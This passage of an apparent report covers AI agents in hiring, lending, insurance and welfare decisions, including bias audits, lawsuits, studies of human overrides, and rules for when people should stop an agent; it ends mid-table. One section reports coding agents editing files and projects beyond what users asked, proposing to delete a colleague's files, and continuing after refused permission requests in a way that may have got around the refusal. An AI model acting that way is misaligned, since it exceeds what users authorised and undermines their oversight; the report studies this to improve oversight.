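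Across 7,909 decisions by four models, Morla and colleagues report consistent differences only in hiring. White men's names received the lowest scores, but the effect was only 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated calls. Three of the models came from one company, and the researchers don't treat the result as a general finding about agents.

### Unequal treatment at any step

AgentFairBench resembles an agent's work more closely than a yes-or-no question does, but each of its tests is still a single call to a model. In one version, the model can request another piece of information before it decides, but never receives it. A real recruiting agent might search a database, rank the people it finds, write to some of them and follow up with those who don't reply.

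Unequal treatment can occur at each of these steps. The search might favour job titles more common among men. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan that found race and gender disparities in language-model systems for retrieving résumés. The agent might then send a warmer message to one candidate than another, or ask one for a missing certificate and reject the other for not including it. The list of rejections won't include people the search never found.

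Small differences can also compound across steps. Suppose Group B's chance of getting through each of four steps is 94% of Group A's. Each step passes the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.94 to the fourth power, or 0.78, which fails. An auditor who looked only at the final ranking would miss most of the disparity.

The cause of unfair decisions may not lie in any single agent, either. Morla and colleagues cite a study in which Madigan and colleagues simulated credit scoring by several agents and found bias that they couldn't attribute to any one agent. A lender that tested each agent separately could therefore miss bias in the combined system.

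A better paired test would repeat the agent's whole task in an isolated copy of the recruiting system. The auditor could change one candidate's name, rerun the search, and compare whether the candidate appeared, where they ranked, and what messages they received.

For real applicants, the log would have to record everyone available at each step, including those the agent passed over. The employer could then calculate each group's selection rate at every step, starting with the original pool, and find where a gap between groups first appeared.

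### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first place to require public bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing on 5 July 2023, requires employers to commission an independent audit each year before they use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion. They must also publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026). Penalties start at $500 for a first violation.

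The audit compares the rates at which groups are selected or score above the median. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although doing so may create evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits measure only unequal outcomes by race and gender. They would not show how the tool treats older or disabled applicants.

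The city's rules also leave out many tools that inform a human decision. They cover a tool only if employers rely on its output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore argue that the law doesn't apply to its agent because a recruiter is involved, even if the recruiter accepts nearly every recommendation.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", partly because of poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies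 and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one.

Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement would lead to more published audits, but they still wouldn't cover age or disability.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit concerning both age and disability, could determine whether the maker of a hiring tool is liable for discrimination. Workday's software handles job applications for thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 applications he made through it were rejected. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that some rejections came within hours,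 which the plaintiffs regard as a sign of automated screening.

The case depends partly on who makes the decision. The law firm Proskauer explains that in July 2024 the court allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acts on behalf of employers, because they had plausibly delegated to it the rejecting or advancing of candidates. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining theory is disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Selection rates therefore matter even if nobody intended the result.

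In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed people with age claims to join the case, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, she refused to dismiss the claims under California law, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The plaintiffs asked in September to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability.

Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions, since each employer chooses which features to switch on and whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most people in the age group. According to Workday, applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed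 feature and from nearly 500 that didn't.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She hasn't ruled on whether the tools discriminate, and the evidence may be too limited for a straightforward audit. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data from the lawsuit doesn't contain it. Without applicants' ages and a record of whom the software scored, nobody can calculate selection rates by age for the people it screened.

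If the court accepts that employers made every decision, responsibility will be spread across hundreds of companies, each of which sees only its own applicants. Workday is better placed to detect a pattern across all of them. On the organisational view, that is a good reason to make the builder test for bias, however much legal blame the employers bear.

### Using sensitive data to detect bias

An employer can't compare selection rates by race if it doesn't know applicants' race. EU data protection law makes such comparisons harder by restricting the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not special categories, so auditors can usually obtain them more easily.

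The EU's AI Act originally limited its exception for bias detection to providers of high-risk systems. The July 2026 amendment that postponed Article 14 also replaced this exception with Article 4a, which also covers deployers and other AI systems and models. A company that uses an ordinary customer-service agent can now rely on Article 4a to check whether the agent treats ethnic groups differently.

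The use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a company must first establish that synthetic, anonymised or other data would not be enough. It must then restrict reuse, secure the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias. In January, the EU's data protection authorities had asked for such tight limits.

The deletion rule may complicate repeated audits. An employer that checks its agent, corrects a bias and deletes the data might have to collect it again after the next update.

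Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment doesn't require anyone to look for bias. It removes a legal obstacle for companies that want to check, but companies that don't want to know can choose not to collect the data unless another rule requires a test.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Even a willing organisation with the right data can fail. Amsterdam spent years on Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications and sent suspicious ones to an investigator. Smart Check wasn't an AI agent, but its history is unusually well documented because the city shared the model's code and test results with journalists. Lighthouse Reports analysed them in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

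The city had chosen a type of model that people can inspect, with 15 inputs and no direct information about ethnicity or gender. It trained the model on past investigations, then tested it by group. Being flagged was the unfavourable decision, since an investigator could demand bank statements or visit the person's home.

| Measure for the first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
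| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants without a problem who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants without a problem | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the fourth, because a flag on a Dutch application was more likely to be a mistake. This is the same conflict as in the hiring example. The figures imply that investigators found problems in about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones, although the city acknowledged that this labelling was partly subjective.

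Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged in each group, so that the burden of needless investigations would be spread evenly. It gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. But full-time parents whose applications had no problem were already more likely to be flagged than other people, and this difference grew.

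The city then used the corrected model on all new applications from June to August 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model led to more investigations but did not find problems at a noticeably higher rate, and the city abandoned it in November.

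Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of the failure. More than half of the training cases had a problem, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants, so the model probably flagged too many people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number flagged but wouldn't necessarily have corrected the reversed bias. The journalists also relied on totals the city calculated for them, and the city couldn't reproduce all of its earlier results exactly.

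The audit helped Amsterdam stop a faulty system after three months. Rotterdam, which used a similar model, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether vulnerable groups were flagged disproportionately.

Amsterdam's caseworkers were also biased before the pilot, when they were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men. During the pilot, the model entirely replaced their initial screening, so the city couldn't find out whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants more fairly.

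## Whether human overrides make decisions better

The case for human approval assumes that people can both notice an agent's mistakes and make better decisions themselves. When a loan officer rejects an agent's recommendation, the officer's own decision replaces it and may be worse. An override helps only if the person is right more often than the agent in the cases where they disagree.

Improving decisions by overriding them is hard when the agent is usually right. Suppose an insurer's agent decides whether to pay 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers override 60 of its decisions, of which 20 were wrong and 40 were right. A random choice of 60 claims would have included only about three errors, so the reviewers are good at spotting doubtful cases. But they have corrected 20 errors and introduced 40, raising the total from 50 to 70. If all errors are equally bad, overriding yes-or-no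 decisions does more good than harm only when more than half of the overridden decisions were wrong.

Errors rarely cost the same. Stopping one $43,200 overpayment could make up for dozens of small mistakes, at least for the insurer.

### When people and AI do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI systems performed alone and together. In over 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the review is a fairly direct test of whether the power to override improves decisions.

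On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better than people, and did better than people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from earlier research that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI.

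| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Compared with accepting every answer from the AI, giving people the final say lowered accuracy by four percentage points when the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, and raised it by 17 points when the task was identifying birds in images. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

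Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They used AI agents to find studies and extract their results, and checked small samples by hand. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. These studies cover many ways of working with AI, so they test overriding less directly.

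The more encouraging half of the earlier finding also looks weaker. In the newer studies, people working with AI did much better than people alone when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the people were. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. If it holds up, even reviewers who are better than the AI may gain little from its advice. As agents improve, fewer reviewers will be better than they are.

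### Hiring and lending with a biased AI

Accuracy is only one reason to keep a person involved. The EU's AI Act also relies on human oversight to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight does this in an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

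The researchers recruited members of the public to play the applicants. These applicants added up numbers for five minutes, then played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The professionals later saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

A third of the professionals worked alone. The others had one of two AI systems that graded applicants on age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI used neither. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

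The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but didn't follow either very closely. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation, but those with an AI earned no more than those without one.

The overrides didn't keep the AI's bias out of the decisions. Professionals working alone favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, they favoured men instead, and Italians were also at a disadvantage. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality bias remained. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices just as much with either AI as without one.

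People who rejected so much of the advice could still absorb its bias, because an override corrects discrimination only in cases where gender or nationality changed the grade. Someone who rejects a recommendation because they prefer younger applicants, for example, leaves the gender bias as it was.

The AI was a simple statistical model, and adding up numbers is a crude stand-in for doing a job. The professionals never learned whether their choices were good. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants asked for more guidance on when to override. They also said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so a reviewer who notices discrimination may still let it pass.

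### Biased advice about equally good candidates

People followed biased advice much more closely in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a US experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025). The 528 participants, recruited online, had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was obviously unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose that person, so every remaining choice included two people from one group and one from the other.

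Each participant did one round without AI and three with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched the average bias in three real language models. Severe bias meant recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Some participants saw bias that fitted American stereotypes, such as White candidates for high-status jobs, and others saw the reverse. These were the results for high-status jobs:

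| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants who showed no racial preference when deciding on their own reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and corrected only about a tenth of the severe bias. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs.

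The design partly explains this. When four equally good candidates compete for three places, a recommendation is a reasonable way to break the tie, and following it doesn't lower the quality of the shortlist. The professionals in Italy and Germany could see differences between applicants that gave them reasons to disagree with a recommendation. But real recruiters also have to choose between similar résumés, and a reviewer who could justify each choice might still pass on the AI's bias.

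Wilson and colleagues looked for ways to reduce the effect. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status. For high-status jobs, these participants' preference for Black and Hispanic candidates was about 13% higher. This is only a trend, since none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Test scores didn't predict participants' choices, so any benefit may have come from being reminded that stereotypes exist.

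Participants' opinions of the AI also mattered, but only to a limited extent. Among those who called its recommendations unimportant, severe bias that fitted the stereotype changed choices by just 4% on average, while severe bias that contradicted it changed them by 49%. They may have recognised and resisted the stereotypical bias but overlooked the one they didn't expect. An agent could pick up an unfamiliar bias, perhaps against applicants from a particular town, and reviewers would know of no stereotype that could help them notice it.

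### Judges, managers and call screeners

Both experiments lasted minutes and involved fictitious jobs or loans. Three older studies followed professionals who could overrule prediction tools at work. The tools were much simpler than today's agents, but the decisions had consequences that researchers could measure.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020 in which 62 judges in a US city decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm estimated the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

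About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants. On average, their decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

These better judges had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and ability to pay bail, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

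The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The better judges' rate barely changed.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li found a similar problem among hiring managers at 15 companies in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015). A test rated applicants for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work, as green, yellow or red. People hired after the companies introduced the test stayed about 25% longer. Managers could still hire whomever they liked, but those who made more exceptions to the ratings hired people who left sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in a manager's exception rate was associated with 6–7% shorter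 stays.

Where Hoffman and colleagues had output data, they found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers. Green and yellow applicants whom a manager passed over for someone rated red, then hired in a later month, stayed 12–14% longer than the red ones hired ahead of them. However, the data don't include job offers, so if every green applicant turned the job down, hiring a yellow one would wrongly count as an exception.

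The best evidence for human overrides comes from call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, but a technical fault made it show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared both the displayed and the correct scores with the screeners' decisions.

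The screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Families in the underestimated cases were also more likely to need help. After an investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of these families, but for only 15% of the others. Many of the errors were small, but screeners coped with large ones too. They investigated the riskiest cases about as often when the tool showed a score more than 12 points too low as when it showed a high score.

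Screeners were less consistent when the score was too high. The tool labeled the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close one. They investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those labeled by mistake. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues did not see as clear a correction of overestimates.

### What good overrides have in common

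The screeners and the better judges both had useful information that the tool lacked. The screeners had heard the call and could open the county's records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They may never have noticed the errors, since someone who forms their own view from the records will disagree with a faulty score without knowing that it is faulty. The screeners had also learned to assess cases before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

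Extra information isn't enough by itself. The weaker judges received the same reports as the better ones, and the hiring managers could draw on interviews and résumés. A reviewer also has to know which facts predict the outcome. For example, an out-of-state address influenced the weaker judges more than it should have.

Pressure can distort overrides as well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote, with little change in defendant misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation for leniency made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. That fits the idea that judges expect less blame when they follow a recommendation, because they can point to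 the algorithm if a released defendant reoffends. A claims reviewer may likewise accept a doubtful recommendation because agreeing with the agent is easier to defend.

Agents could make good overrides rarer by removing the reviewer's main advantage, which is access to information the tool lacks. The Allegheny tool reduced hundreds of pieces of data to one number and did not use anything said in the phone call. An agent built on a language model could read the full records and a transcript of the call. A reviewer who saw only the same documents could add little unless they were better at interpreting them. They could add more if they had spoken to the family or knew that the records were out of date.

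People can also contribute without having the final say. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on research that pooled separate diagnoses by people and AI systems for more than 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than people or AI systems alone because the two made different mistakes, which cancelled out. The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when tasks were divided into parts. For example, an insurer might have an employee phone the repair company and leave the arithmetic to the agent.

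### Auditing the overrides

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers' overrides help only if it records both the agent's original recommendation and the final decision. It also has to sample the recommendations that reviewers accepted, since those include any errors they should have overridden.

A simple count of overrides can be unfair to the reviewer, because a manager with no green applicants has to hire a yellow one. Hoffman and colleagues therefore divided the number of exceptions each manager made by the number they could have made. Suppose a manager has ten green and five yellow applicants for four jobs, and hires three green and one yellow. The yellow applicant was hired over seven green ones, which counts as seven exceptions. The maximum was 40, from hiring four yellow applicants over all ten green ones, so the exception rate is 7 ÷ 40, or 17.5%.

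If a loan officer approves more applicants than the agent would, the officer will probably see more defaults, even if both judge risk equally well. To account for this, the bank could follow the method of Angelova and colleagues. For an officer who approves 70% of applicants, it would compare the default rate among those applicants with the rate among the 70% that the agent ranked as least risky. Because both groups are the same size, any difference comes from which applicants were chosen.

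Some of the agent's 70% will be people the officer rejected, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem again, and it can make the result very uncertain. When Angelova and colleagues made only best-case and worst-case assumptions about detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. They reached their estimate of 90% by extrapolating from the defendants whom more lenient judges had released. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. A bank that lets officers pick their own cases couldn't use this method.

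Recording reviewers' reasons can help separate useful overrides from harmful ones. The insurer could ask reviewers to write down, before anyone learns the outcome, what information they had that the agent lacked. If overrides marked "customer sent a corrected estimate" usually turn out well and those marked "looked suspicious" usually don't, the insurer knows which kind to encourage.

People don't always know or admit their reasons, so Angelova and colleagues also used an indirect test. For each group of judges, they built a model that predicted the group's decisions from the information available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, which suggests that the other things they considered were useful. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so the other things they considered were mostly noise.

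To check overrides for bias, an auditor can take cases with the same recommendation and compare how often reviewers reverse it for each group. The auditor needs to count reversals in each direction separately, because a reviewer might readily refuse claims the agent approved for one group but be reluctant to approve those it rejected. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, they found no significant change in racial disparities after the county introduced the tool. Equal override rates don't prove that the result is fair, because fair reviewers should override a biased agent more often for the group it harms.

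When reviewers adopt an agent's bias, they agree with its recommendations, so the bias doesn't show up in the override figures. The insurer could detect it by hiding the recommendation in a random share of cases, much as both hiring experiments included decisions made without AI. If reviewers treat two groups alike without the agent's advice but differently after seeing it, the advice is influencing them.

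EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. However, such data may include too few cases to judge individuals. The judges handled about 600 cases each on average, but Angelova and colleagues could only estimate what share of them did worse than the algorithm and could not reliably identify which ones. An insurer with a few dozen overrides per reviewer would learn more by pooling the overrides and comparing types than by ranking reviewers.

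## When a person should intervene or override

An insurer's reviewers can't judge every action an agent takes, so the insurer has to decide beforehand when a person should intervene. It first needs to define what the agent is allowed to do. It can then weigh the harm a doubtful action might cause against what would be lost by stopping it.

### Writing down the limits

Operating limits are easiest to enforce when a program can measure them. For its water-damage agent, the insurer might write the following.

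| Type of limit | Example | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Assess and pay water-damage claims on home policies | Staff handle any other claim |
| Data | Read this customer's policy and claim documents only | The system blocks access |
| Recipients | Pay the policyholder or an approved repair company | The agent asks a person |
| Spending | $10,000 per payment and $200,000 per day | The agent pauses for approval |
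| Time | 30 minutes per claim | The agent pauses and reports its progress |
| Error rate | At most 5% of payments wrong in a monthly sample | A person approves every payment again |
| Conditions of use | Legible documents, and no major flood in the area | Staff take over the affected claims |

Some companies already set limits like these for each job. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's official guidance, describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, caps expenses and limits the total bank transfer. Hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The transfer limit is base salary plus a margin, so an overpayment smaller than the margin could still get through.

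IMDA recommends using access controls rather than written instructions wherever possible. For example, an agent without a web search tool doesn't need an instruction not to search the web. The guidance also suggests that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have.

Conditions of use are the hardest limits to write because nobody can list every unusual situation. The EDPS cites a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. It argues that operators' awareness of such weaknesses isn't enough, and that the system itself should have safeguards against operating outside its intended conditions. For the insurer, a flood warning from the weather service could automatically suspend payments in the area.

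### Within its permissions but outside the task

An agent exceeds its permissions when it does something its limits forbid, such as paying a company that isn't on the approved list. It can also stay within its permissions but do more than the user asked. A program can often detect the first problem by applying a rule, but detecting the second requires knowing what the user wanted.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about their experience with agents and surveyed another 115. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others too. Another interviewee found that agents with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's README, its introductory document. Neither user had asked for this work, although both had given the agents the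 access needed to do it.

In a third case, a practitioner debugging with OpenAI's Codex refused several permission requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but continued the task another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it had found a legitimate alternative or got around the refusal. The survey didn't ask about unexpected behaviour, so the study shows that these problems occur but not how often.

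Automated checks struggle with the same distinction. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checks in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check approved the deletion.

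Across the operations tasks, the three checks approved 54–93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. They also blocked legitimate actions about as often as illegitimate ones. But 132 of the 143 illegitimate actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the checks had no access to those rules.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that limited what the agent could touch, for example by environment, owner and software component. The checks missed 8–26% of those 132 actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Stronger models had not brought a comparable improvement.

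In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the share of Claude Code's runs with out-of-scope actions rose from 0% to 17.1% when they removed the statement of what the user had authorised.

These results are a good reason to state the scope of a task explicitly, but the researchers knew exactly which limits to state, and ordinary users may not. In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules in advance saw about 40% fewer prompts than people who approved every action, but they also blocked less of the overreach. The insurer would probably do better to have someone who knows its systems write the standard limits and let employees add restrictions for a particular claim.

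### A rule for stopping an action

Limits can't settle every case. A $9,000 payment to an approved repair company may be within all of them and still look odd. Whether to stop it depends on three quantities:

- p is the chance that the action is wrong.
- H is the harm if it runs and is wrong.
- C is the cost of stopping it if it is right.

Letting the action run has an expected cost of p × H. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. A person should therefore stop the action when:

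pH > (1 − p)C

Rearranging this gives a threshold for p:

p > C / (C + H)

If the penalty is 1 for stopping a correct action and 50 for letting a wrong one run, a person should intervene when the probability that the action is wrong exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If the penalty for letting a wrong action run is only 5, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. Turan chose these penalties for coding agents.

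The insurer can use dollars instead. Suppose holding up a correct payment costs $40 in staff time and inconvenience to the customer. If a $48,000 payment might be $43,200 too high, the insurer should stop it when the chance of error is above about 0.09%. For a $200 payment that might not be owed at all, the threshold is about 17%. A reviewer who is "fairly sure" both payments are correct should still stop the larger one.

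Common advice about when to interrupt an agent fits this rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists reversibility, scope, confidence, cost and novelty as factors. An action that is irreversible, expensive or affects other people has a higher H, while an unfamiliar action or an agent's doubt about the request suggests a higher p. The practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues also seem to consider both H and p. About 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests.

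Companies will rarely calculate a threshold for every action, but they can sort actions into groups. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, scored types of IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the safest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

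### What the rule leaves out

The cost of stopping an action depends on how long the stop lasts. A ten-minute pause might cost the insurer $40, but a family that spends the weekend in a hotel because nobody approved their repairs might lose $400. At that cost, the threshold for stopping the $48,000 payment rises from 0.09% to 0.9%. Waiting to intervene can also increase the harm. If an agent may be wrongly deleting records, the reviewer should pause it before investigating.

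The rule also requires an estimate of p, and people can't reliably tell a 1% chance of error from a 3% chance by looking at one claim. AI models have trouble with this too. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail. It was very good at ranking runs by risk, but for two of the three agents its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 25 and 36 percentage points. Adjusting the probabilities reduced these errors to about 14 and 15 points, which is still far too imprecise for a 2% threshold.

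Error rates from past audits are a better starting point. If 4% of payments based on handwritten estimates were wrong, the insurer can use 4% for the next such payment unless it looks unusual. Where the insurer can't credibly estimate either p or H, as with deleting the only copy of a customer's file, a fixed checkpoint is safer than a calculation.

Interrupting an agent midway can itself cause harm. Vasudev and colleagues had their model intervene when it predicted that an agent would fail, either by undoing the agent's last action or by adding a warning. On a set of research questions, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5% at best. The other two agents did not improve either, because the interruptions derailed runs that would have succeeded.

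The researchers derived a threshold much like the one above. If r is the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues and d is the share of successful runs it spoils, intervening raises the success rate only when the agent's failure rate is above:

d / (r + d)

In a pilot of 50 simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed about 89% of the time. In the full test, intervention raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The interventions were crude and gave the agent no new facts. A person who tells the agent that the estimate is for $4,800 should rescue far more runs. A pilot this small is easy to run, and a company could use the same method to test its reviewers' interventions.

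A late stop may also prevent only part of the harm. If r is now the share of the harm it would prevent, the threshold becomes C / (C + rH). When H is 50 and stopping would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises from 2% to 17%.

Finally, the rule treats each action separately, so it can't detect many small losses that add up. Catching those requires a limit on total losses. The rule also doesn't account for the effect of each extra question on a tired reviewer.

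### Stopping without replacing the decision

A 2% chance of error can justify stopping a payment but not changing the amount. The payment is still 98% likely to be correct, so a reviewer who changed the amount would almost certainly make things worse.

For a yes-or-no decision where either mistake would be equally bad, reversing the agent's decision helps only if p, the probability that the agent is wrong, is above 50%. If p is between 2% and 50%, the reviewer should hold the payment and look for evidence.

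The standard is different when there are many possible answers. The reviewer may be 90% sure that $48,000 is wrong without knowing the right amount. If their own guess of $6,000 has only a 5% chance of being right, it is less likely to be right than the agent's figure, which has a 10% chance. They should open the repair estimate or phone the repair company. If the question is technical, such as whether a burst pipe could have caused the damage, they should refer the claim to someone qualified to judge it.

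When the reviewer can't wait, the insurer might pay an amount that nobody disputes, perhaps $3,000 towards urgent repairs, and settle the rest later. This limits the harm from delay without committing the insurer to either figure.

The power to stop an agent doesn't imply the ability to do better, as the overrides by judges and hiring managers showed.

### Choosing a response

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people need options between letting a system run and shutting it down. One of his examples is the automatic brake in trucks, which sometimes reacts when a car merges in front. Some drivers switch it off and forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the brake briefly and then restored it would be safer. Herrmann derived his classification of interventions from theory and didn't test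 it in experiments.

For an AI agent, the options range from a question to a shutdown.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A fact is unclear and nothing harmful is about to happen | Ask where the $48,000 came from |
| Redirect | The goal is right but the method is wrong | Tell the agent to use the repair company's estimate |
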